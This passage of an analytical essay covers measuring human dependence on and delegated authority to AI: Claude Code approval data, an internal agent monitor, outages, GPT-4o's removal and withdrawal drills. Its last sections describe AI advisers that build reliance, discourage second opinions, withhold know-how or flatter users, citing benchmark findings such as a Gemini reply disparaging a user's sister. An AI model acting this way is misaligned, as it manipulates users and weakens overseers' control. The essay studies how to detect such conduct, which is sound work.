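Rating each conversation separately also affects the severity levels. A conversation can be rated "severe" for actions only if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. If an official did this in one conversation of 200 messages, it could be rated "severe". If she asked the same 200 questions in separate conversations over a year, each might be rated "mild" or "none", although she would have handed over just as many decisions.

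The scale for reliance has a similar gap. It comes closest to measuring dependence, since its severe level describes a person who cannot function without the AI. But the rating has to be based on what people write, such as a complaint about a message limit. Someone who depends heavily on Claude and has never lost access to it may have no reason to mention that dependence. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and analysis across many conversations to fill these gaps.

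### When people stop approving each step

Conversations show people accepting advice, but usually don't show whether they acted on it. Records are clearer for *agents*, AI systems with tools for actions such as running programs or sending messages. Someone has to give an agent permission to act, and software can log when they do.

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In early 2026, its default setting required users to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for how people used these controls:

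| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40%, by about 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still supervise the agent, but rather than approve every step, they let it work and intervene when something goes wrong.

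That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Others may have always wanted automatic approval but taken time to change the setting, as Anthropic notes. Interruptions are not always a sign of control either. People interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information in about a third of cases, but in 17 per cent they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

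Better performance may justify some of the change. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In Anthropic's data from businesses and developers who build their own products on Claude, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where supervision might matter more. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

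More recent figures show why approval rates are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of its plans for whole tasks. The figure for single actions alone would suggest that users had handed over almost everything, when many were still deciding what the agent should do.

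The 97 per cent could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing that an automated check should replace human approval.

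The ordinary approval rate would hardly have revealed the problem. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that two developers each refuse 2,900 of the harmless ones. The first also refuses all 100 dangerous requests and so approves 97 per cent of the total. The second refuses only 14 of the dangerous requests and lets the other 86 through, but still approves only about 97.1 per cent of the total.

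In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. More sessions would then run without step-by-step human approval even if users' trust in the agent had not changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer. If so, a rise in delegated authority may reflect the company's choice, and analysts comparing figures from before and after August need to separate the effect of the new default from any change in users' trust.

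### When Claude "leads" the research

Anthropic has also tried to measure delegation across a whole organisation. In September 2026 it published a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

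Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Claude "leads" at AL4, but the person still sets the task. The index measures who does the work, which may be very different from who decides what work to do, so it does not show that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research projects. A researcher could choose the question and leave the entire experiment to Claude, or she could write all the code herself to test an idea Claude suggested. The index would show much more delegation in the first case, but Claude might have more influence over the research in the second.

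The size of the increase also depends on where the scale puts the boundary between AL3 and AL4. If much of the work in February was just below the boundary, a modest improvement could have moved a large share of it across. Anthropic based the index on internal messages and other company records, and notes that its own models made the ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key measurements.

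According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. A low blocking rate, like a high approval rate, could mean either that the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the monitor missed dangerous actions.

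Figures on other organisations' use of Claude are less detailed. An analysis described in Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) found that 77 per cent of companies' use through Anthropic's programming interface followed automation patterns, often with the whole task handed over. Anthropic (2026) added a rating of how much autonomy people give Claude in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index. Anthropic reported that just over half of conversations on the ordinary chatbot involved people learning, getting feedback or developing a piece of work with Claude. None of these figures measures how important the tasks were. For example, a company that uses Claude to sort 10,000 invoices has handed over the whole task but very little authority.

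### Speeches in parliament

Evidence of governments' use of AI often has to come from the finished text. Sharma and colleagues mention a 2025 article in *Pimlico Journal* that examined sudden increases in certain language in the official record of the UK's House of Commons. According to its title, MPs are "almost certainly" using ChatGPT to generate speeches. Sharma and colleagues write, more cautiously, that some MPs appear to use AI to help write speeches.

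Even if the article is right, a change in wording cannot show who chose the argument. One MP might tell a chatbot to write a three-minute speech against a new motorway. Another might ask it whether to oppose the motorway and read out the answer. Both speeches could contain the same phrases, although the chatbot influenced only the second MP's position. If an MP took the chatbot's advice but wrote the speech herself, its wording would not reveal the chatbot's influence.

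A ministry could learn more by keeping officials' instructions to the AI, its drafts and the final documents. Auditors could then see whether an official had decided on a position before asking for a draft, and whether anyone changed the substance afterwards. A small number of changes would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since officials have little reason to rewrite a draft that matches what they wanted to say.

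### Signing everything

A transport minister who signs whatever an adviser recommends is in effect letting the adviser decide, even though the adviser has no formal permission to approve anything.

The ministry might also let an agent pay invoices without asking, but only those that match an order a person has already approved. The agent then has formal permission to spend millions of pounds but almost no influence over what the money buys. An auditor who looked only at permissions would think this agent had more power than the adviser.

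Approval and override rates can give an early sign that the minister is losing control of the decision. Suppose she rejected 12 of every 100 recommendations in the adviser's first year and only 3 in its second. She may have stopped reading them. But the adviser may also have improved, leaving a careful minister less to reject, or it may have learned to recommend projects she already likes.

To find out, the ministry could plant ten faulty recommendations each year and stop them before they took effect. If the minister found 8 of the 10 in both years, her checking had probably not declined. A drop from 8 to 2 would probably mean that it had, but a drop from 8 to 6 could easily be chance. Outside engineers who didn't know the minister's preferences could also judge the quality of the genuine recommendations, which would help to show whether the adviser had improved or merely learned to please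 her.

Many decisions have no faulty option to plant, because the choice between a motorway and a tram line depends partly on values. For these, the minister could write down her own choice before seeing the recommendation. The table shows two ministers who each end up following 97 of 100 recommendations, assuming that neither abandons a choice that already matched the advice:

| Out of 100 recommendations | First minister | Second minister |
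|---|---|---|
| Matched her own first choice | 95 | 57 |
| Changed her choice to match | 2 | 40 |
| Kept a different choice | 3 | 3 |

Both ministers have an approval rate of 97 per cent and an override rate of 3 per cent, but the adviser changed only 2 of the first minister's decisions, compared with 40 of the second's. This doesn't show that the second minister was wrong to change her mind, since the adviser may have given her good reasons. The method may understate the adviser's everyday influence, because someone who has to commit to an answer first will probably think harder than someone who is only asked to sign. It also can't detect any influence the adviser had by choosing which projects to put before the ministers.

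### Indicators for a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that authority could also pass to AI systems across an entire economy, without a sudden takeover or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. Economies and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people could gradually lose influence over the institutions. (Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both this paper and the Claude study.)

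Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive much of the change. If AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment or suppliers, a company that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that does not. Its managers could then hand decisions to AI even if they disliked doing so and no AI had tried to persuade them, so a study of persuasion or attachment would not detect the handover.

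One indicator that Kulveit and colleagues propose is the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Nobody appears to publish that figure for a whole economy. The available measurements cover related matters:

| Indicator | Who collects it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Apparently nobody, for a whole economy | – |
| Labour's share of national income | Economic statisticians | Who makes the decisions |
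| Share of AI research that AI leads | Anthropic, about itself | Who chooses the research |
| Share of coding sessions without step-by-step approval | Anthropic, about Claude Code | How much the user had already decided |
| Disempowerment potential in conversations | Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, about Claude | Influence across conversations |

Labour's share of national output has the longest record. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the US it has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. But it measures who gets paid rather than who makes decisions. If a company kept all its managers and they approved whatever an AI recommended, labour's share would not change. It could also fall because robots replaced warehouse workers, even if people still made every important decision.

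*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measurements, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for evidence from inside companies, because public tests of a model's abilities cannot show how much it is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what companies currently release as patchy and voluntary.

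Even if the law required reporting, someone would still have to define "mainly." Suppose an AI system finds a company to buy, values it and drafts the offer, and the board approves the purchase after a ten-minute discussion. The company could truthfully report that the board made the decision. To find out whether the AI made it in practice, someone would have to know what the board would have done if the AI had recommended something else. That would take a test like the minister's, repeated across many companies, and few boards are likely to agree to one during an acquisition.

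## What happens when an AI system is taken away

Records of use show how much work people give an AI system, but not what they would lose without it. A hospital that consults a chatbot for ten minutes a week could lose more than a writer who uses one for six hours a day, because the writer may be able to replace it within a few hours, while the hospital may have nobody left who can do the work.

The most direct way to find out whether people depend on an AI system is to take it away. Sharma and colleagues used the same idea when they instructed their classifier to rate people as not dependent if they could function normally without Claude, however much they used it.

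Companies and governments have sometimes withdrawn AI systems, and services also break down. Researchers treat these events as *natural experiments* because users lose access to AI at a time that neither they nor the researchers chose.

### Measuring what a firm would lose

Dependence on an AI system is what people would still lose if it were taken away and they switched to the best substitute, such as another AI product, older software or extra staff.

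Suppose a firm produces 100 units a day with the help of an AI system. On the day it loses the system, output falls to 40. Staff relearn old methods and set up a rival product, and output climbs evenly to 90 over the next 50 days, then stays there. The daily shortfall shrinks from 60 to 10, an average of 35, so the firm loses 50 × 35 = 1,750 units during the recovery. After that it loses 10 units a day unless it finds something better.

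A neighbouring firm uses the same AI system for just as many hours but keeps a rival product installed. Its output falls to 90 for one day and then settles at 99. Over 250 working days it loses 259 units, while the firm without a ready substitute loses 3,750. An inspector who looked only at hours of use would rate the two firms as equally dependent.

The loss can also be larger than the original benefit. If the firm without a substitute produced 70 units a day before it adopted the AI, the system raised its daily output by 30 units, but losing it cuts output by 60 on the first day. This can happen because people who knew the old methods may have since left or forgotten them.

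Anyone making these calculations has to put a value on the lost output, subtract what the firm saves in subscription fees, and choose a time period, but does not need to consider the AI's goals. The choice of period matters because the same firm looks far more dependent in its first week without the AI than a year later.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April. The ban let researchers compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so the ban is evidence about the early days of chatbots, not about how much programmers depend on AI now.

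Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at the first few days. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for 16 weeks. They reached different results:

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
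| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Overall output during the ban | No clear change | 6.4% lower |
| Less experienced programmers | Produced more | Lost the most output |

In the four-day study, the chance that a less experienced user did any productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 23 per cent. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been distracting beginners or giving them faulty code whose errors they struggled to spot. The result is fragile, because an earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a short-lived fall in output.

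In the longer study, output was about 8 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. The larger loss in the fourth week is odd, because the loss should have kept shrinking if programmers were gradually finding substitutes. Only the falls in the first and fourth weeks were distinguishable from chance, the fourth only weakly. Output returned to normal after the ban.

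The two teams even disagree about which substitutes existed. Bonabi and colleagues write that no rival general-purpose chatbot was publicly available in these countries, while Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working. Many Italians also seem to have got round the ban, since Google searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped.

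Both studies also include people who had never used ChatGPT. If only a third of the Italian programmers used it, a fall of 6.4 per cent across all of them would mean a fall of about 19 per cent among its users. The ban is therefore only a rough measure of how much users depended on ChatGPT, even in 2023.

### When the service fails

Chatbot outages are much more common than bans, and they provide more recent evidence. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger for digital currency. Traders there write programs that buy and sell automatically. The ledger records both the release of each new program and its trades, so Wu could study writing software separately from using it.

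On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders' addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 82 per cent the next day, 66 per cent on the third day and 123 per cent on the fourth, although that rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, with a margin of error that extended almost to no change. Wu's explanation is that an outage interrupts programs at different stages of writing and testing, and people finish some of them later.

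Traders could switch to another company's AI during an outage, so the fall reflects what they lost even after using whatever substitute they could find that day. That is close to the definition of dependence. But the ledger does not record who used AI. Releases of other kinds of program by the same traders did not clearly fall, and Wu takes this as a sign that nothing else had stopped the traders from working. It could also mean that those programs were simple enough to write without AI.

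Programs that were already running kept making the common kinds of trade at about their usual rate. A company could therefore lose its AI system and seem unaffected for weeks, because the software the AI had helped write would still work. The company's dependence on the AI would become visible only when something needed changing.

Investors in ordinary shares also seem to rely on chatbots. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that trading by small investors fell by 5.6 per cent during ChatGPT outages. Singapore Management University describes research by Professor Lin's team that put the fall at roughly 10 per cent of average trading volume. Lin compares this with a fall of 3 to 7 per cent on the first full day of a power cut that affected 0.5 per cent of US electricity customers. A ChatGPT outage can affect all of its users at once, so the comparison doesn't show that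 ChatGPT is more important than electricity.

Outages can also provide evidence about influence. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that estimated "AI sentiment", roughly the view an AI model would give of a share. Small investors' trades began to match this sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match weakened during outages. This suggests that ChatGPT affected which shares they bought and sold, whereas a drop in the number of trades suggests only that people found it useful.

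Most outages end within hours, so they are a poor guide to longer withdrawals. People who expect the service back by the afternoon may wait for it, and they have no time to train anyone or install a replacement. The loss measured over an hour may be much larger than it would be once people had adapted, or it may consist entirely of work that they finish the next day.

Some people also keep part of what they gained from an AI after losing access to it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace even when it was down, perhaps because they had learned its methods.

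### Skills that fade

The opposite can happen when an AI does something that people would otherwise practise. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined this in Polish doctors who use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the video.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres. It compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they did without AI in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

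The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not assign patients at random. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the unaided examinations would have found fewer even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The season or other changes over time might also have contributed. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors' unaided performance falls after they have worked with AI.

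Beginners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with a similar system did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors. Still, the same markings could plausibly teach beginners where to look while allowing experts to look less carefully.

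If the Polish result is right, doctors at a hospital that gives up its AI would find adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Nobody would notice this decline in skill while the system was working. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models the problem mathematically. People who leave their thinking to AI build up a "debt" of missing skill, and when the AI fails or cannot handle a problem, they lose output in proportion to the size of the debt and the severity of the disruption. Production figures from ordinary days would therefore give little warning of the loss.

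### People who will not work without it

To study a planned withdrawal of AI, researchers need participants who will agree to it. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, had difficulty with this in a study of experienced programmers (METR, 2026). It paid them to work on their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. In METR's earlier study, which used AI tools from early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

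METR began a new study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

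AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for programmers from the earlier study and 4 per cent for new recruits, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study are those AI helps most. Suppose AI saves a programmer 5 per cent of her time on half her work and 80 per cent on the other half. If she submits only the first half, the study will measure a saving of 5 per cent instead of her overall 42.5 per cent.

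The refusals probably don't reflect dependence alone, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers may also be wrong about how much AI helps them, and someone who hates working without it can still get nearly as much done. METR warns that programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps can be quite unreliable.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described widespread unhappiness on a ChatGPT forum the next day, mostly about the loss of GPT-4o.

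OpenAI soon gave in and restored the model for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. A Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored* describes a 72-hour revolt, after which chief executive Sam Altman announced the model's return on Sunday 10 August.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In terms of dependence, these are different losses. Someone who needs a few weeks to adapt has a temporary loss, like the firm during its 50 days of recovery. For someone attached to GPT-4o itself, a more capable model may be no substitute at all. (The experiments on attachment found that people could want a system's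 company without finding it more useful.)

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day, or 100,000 people out of every 100 million. If the figure included people without a subscription, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports that some users mourned the model.

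The protests therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. People liked its style, which critics called dangerously sycophantic, and some of them paid OpenAI every month. This explains the delay without supposing that the model wanted to survive or helped organise its defenders. A search of GPT-4o's behaviour for attempts to resist shutdown could have found none, even though the model's effect on users had already delayed its removal.

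The delay also had limits, since OpenAI kept the power to remove the model and used it once few people were choosing it. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the second removal and said that newer models had made the change easier. It might have found it harder to go ahead if more people had been using the model, or if its users had lacked an acceptable alternative.

### One model, one company or all AI

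GPT-4o's users lost one model but could still use others from OpenAI. Losing all of a company's models would usually be worse, and losing all AI worse still, because users would have fewer substitutes.

In an earlier example, an AI adviser's forecasts saved the transport ministry £10 million a year, and a rival company's product would have saved £9 million. Suppose that the adviser's supplier also offers an older model that would save £9.8 million. The ministry's dependence is then:

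| What the ministry loses | Best substitute | Yearly loss | Who could use this as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | The supplier's older model | £0.2 million | The supplier, though not by much |
| Everything from the supplier | The rival's product | £1 million | The supplier, or a government that can give it orders |
| All AI | Staff and older software | £10 million or more | Suppliers acting together, or a government |

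The supplier could raise its price by almost £1 million a year before the ministry would gain by switching. This illustrates Emerson's point that one side's power comes from the other side's need. No single company could exploit the whole £10 million, because the ministry would go to a rival. But even if the ministry can replace any one supplier, it may be unable to stop using AI, and so may have to tolerate faults shared by every available product.

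Governments can also cut off a supplier's customers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

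Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers lost access to particular models but could still use Anthropic's AI. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate government approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). During those weeks, the government could forbid or permit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Anthropic had little control over who used them and the models themselves had none.

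### Practising without AI

An organisation can test its dependence on AI without waiting for an outage or a government order by holding a *withdrawal drill*, in which staff work without an AI system for a set time. The organiser can choose the days at random, so that the drill doesn't always fall in a quiet week, and can check the quality of the work as well as the quantity. The organiser could also block one model on some days, one company's products on others and all AI on the rest, to estimate separately how much staff depend on that model, that company and AI in general.

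A small trial by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, suggests what a drill might reveal. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, including students, a programmer and an English teacher, to go without chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some lowered their standards, including a student who stopped polishing her English emails, and some put tasks off until the study was over. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week.

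Participants also reported benefits. They said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and two found human help more useful than a chatbot's. The trial was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how common any of these reactions would be, but it suggests what to look for. A ministry that counted only finished tasks would miss both the lower standards and the postponed work.

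Drills can do harm. In the first five days without its AI, the firm with no ready substitute would lose almost 290 units, nearly three days' normal output. In a hospital, a drill could lead to missed cancers, so testing doctors on recorded examinations would be safer. Staff may also cheat. Oh and colleagues had to exclude an eleventh participant for not following the rules.

Short drills can overstate the lasting loss, because people have no time to set up a substitute. The firm loses almost 60 units a day in the first week but only 10 a day in the long run. Short drills also tend to understate how much skill people have lost, because staff can leave the hardest tasks until the AI comes back and keep using documents and software that it helped them produce.

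A short drill may also fail to reveal a lost skill because nobody needs it during the drill. Suppose the ministry's engineers have forgotten how to recalculate a bridge's safe load by hand, and there is a 2 per cent chance on any working day that someone needs this done. The chance of this happening during a four-day drill is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8 per cent. Even over 50 working days, it is only about 64 per cent. The organiser would do better to give the engineers a bridge calculation than to wait for one to come up.

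Regular drills might also preserve the skills they test. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised the skill people retained from 0.127 to 0.346, where 1 is the maximum. Under other assumptions, the improvement ranged from 1.2-fold to 11-fold, and none of the data came from a real workplace. A quarter of the time is more than one day a week. If the firm's output fell from 100 to 40 on those days, it would lose 15 per cent of its total production, at least until practice improved its output without AI.

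A cheaper approach would be to repeat the same few tests each year. If the engineers took five days to produce a traffic forecast without AI in the first year and nine days in the third, the ministry would have evidence that it was becoming more dependent on AI, even if its use of the adviser had not changed.

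## Whether growing influence is a warning sign whatever the AI wants

Researchers can't tell from the ministry's growing dependence whether its adviser is honest and useful or is quietly making itself hard to remove. To detect dangerous systems by watching their influence, researchers therefore need evidence that influence grows differently when a system has harmful goals.

### What each measure requires

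The table lists what an analyst must know to compute each of five measures. This shows how far each measure depends on the AI's goals or on any view about what is good for people. "Human-side power" means what people can still achieve, as in the measures by Oberman and by Heitzig and Potham.

| Measure | Must the analyst know the AI's goals? | People's interests? | What would otherwise have happened? | Can anyone collect it now? |
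|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | No | No | Yes, from a control group | Yes in experiments, rarely in ordinary use |
| Compliance rate | No | No | No, so the rate cannot show influence | Yes, wherever someone records both advice and decisions |
| Dependence | No | Yes, to put a value on the loss | Yes: what people could do with the best substitute | Partly, from outages and drills |
| Delegated authority | No | Yes, to judge which decisions matter | Yes, to find authority that nobody formally granted | Formal permissions yes, authority in practice seldom |
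| Human-side power | No, but some versions need a forecast of the AI's behaviour | Yes, as a list of things people might want | Yes: what people could achieve for each aim | Only in small simulations |

All five are goal-independent in the plain sense. Unlike POWER, they also need no assumption about which goals an AI is likely to have.

The persuasive effect and the compliance rate do not show whether anyone is worse off. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on a language model and not getting the desired result. The result may be clear at once for a factual question but take days or weeks to emerge for advice or planning. By this definition, officials who relied on a wrong traffic forecast from a model would be overrelying on it even if their own forecast would have been worse.

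Scoring a model's persuasiveness is easier than agreeing on what the score measures. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) applies published tests of persuasiveness to the same models to see whether the same ones come out as most persuasive on each test. If the results reliably differ, the tests cannot all be measuring the same thing, but matching results would not prove that any of the tests measures persuasion.

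Questionnaires are an inexpensive way to study dependence. The scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) separates instrumental dependence, in which people need a language model for tasks they could once do alone, from relational dependence, in which they put it ahead of human company. The answers show how dependent people feel, which may differ from what they would lose without the model. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of behaviour that go with measured overreliance, a first step towards real-time detection that inspectors may one day be able to use.

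The table doesn't show whether a rise in any of these measures is a warning sign regardless of what the AI wants. That depends on how often the same rise occurs with harmless systems.

### Why growing trust reveals little about motive

An AI system is *misaligned* if its goals conflict with those its developers intended. Suppose 100 of 2,000 AI advisers, or 5 per cent, are misaligned. Users' trust grows in 95 of these. It also grows in 1,710 of the 1,900 well-behaved advisers, or 90 per cent, because honest and useful advice earns trust. If an inspector picks an adviser at random and finds that trust in it has grown, the chance that it is misaligned is 95 in 1,805, or about 5.3 per cent.

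Now suppose that some other behaviour appears in 40 per cent of the misaligned advisers but only 4 per cent of the well-behaved ones.

| What the inspector sees | Misaligned advisers (of 100) | Well-behaved advisers (of 1,900) | Probability that the adviser is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Trust has grown | 95 | 1,710 | About 5.3% |
| The rarer behaviour | 40 | 76 | About 34% |

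These rates are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between a behaviour's rate among misaligned advisers and its rate among the others. Growth in trust is only 1.06 times as common among the misaligned advisers, while the rarer behaviour is ten times as common. Measuring trust more precisely would not change the ratio of 1.06.

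Even for the rarer behaviour, nearly two-thirds of the advisers that show it are well-behaved, and 60 of the 100 misaligned ones never show it. An inspector could reasonably investigate an adviser further for showing it, but the behaviour is weak grounds for declaring an adviser dangerous, and its absence does not show that one is safe.

Looking for several behaviours helps only if they provide separate evidence. Suppose a second behaviour is as common as the first in each group of advisers and, within each group, occurs independently of it. About 16 misaligned advisers and 3 well-behaved ones would show both, so the probability that an adviser showing both is misaligned would rise to about 84 per cent. But if the two behaviours always appear together, perhaps because the same training produces them, the probability stays at 34 per cent after seeing the second.

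### Behaviours that might be better evidence

A more informative sign would be behavior that helps an adviser gain or keep influence but does little for the people it advises. For example, an adviser might build reliance at the expense of its task, discourage people from seeking second opinions or substitutes, withhold what they need to manage without it, or seek influence that its task does not require.

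**Building reliance at the expense of the task.** An adviser that wins trust with accurate forecasts has done nothing suspicious. It would be more worrying if its answers were worse than it could give but more likely to bring officials back. Oberman's model treats this as a choice between answering and cultivating. Researchers could test for it by asking an adviser the same questions twice, once saying that this is the last consultation and once saying that the official will return every week for a year. Engineers would then compare the answers without knowing which was which. If they consistently found the returning official's answers less useful, the adviser would seem to be sacrificing quality to build the relationship.

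Existing tests approach this less directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, or people's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. In one set of 500 tests, a simulated user asked for guidance on a problem but did not want to be given the answer. The average score for encouraging learning was 33.5 per cent. Typically, the model explained each step and then gave the answer anyway, which left the user with little to work out. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation: developers train models to answer questions.

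**Discouraging second opinions and substitutes.** In a test, an official could tell the adviser that she plans to consult a rival product. The rival would be better than the adviser in half the trials and worse in the other half, and the adviser would have the data to tell which. An adviser that discouraged her in both cases would be protecting its position. The test needs both cases because "don't use that tool, its traffic data are out of date" may be excellent advice when the rival is worse.

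Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, looked for related behaviour in personal conversations. They had ten current models talk to simulated teenagers and adults for up to six turns, and another AI model judged each conversation. The models often failed to avoid behaviour that could draw people closer to the AI or away from others:

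| Behaviour | Conversations in which the model avoided it |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to continue or come back | 1.7% |
| Using pet names or terms of endearment | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Excessive flattery and praise | 36.7% |

In one conversation, a simulated user complained that her sister had given her unwanted advice about her stress at work. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash first said its replies were different from human understanding. When the user pressed it to compare itself with her sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

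The ministry could test whether its adviser withholds what people need to manage alone. It could ask the adviser to write instructions for producing a forecast without its help, then have engineers follow them. If the instructions repeatedly left out a step that the adviser itself used, that would be evidence of withholding, provided the adviser could explain other things clearly.

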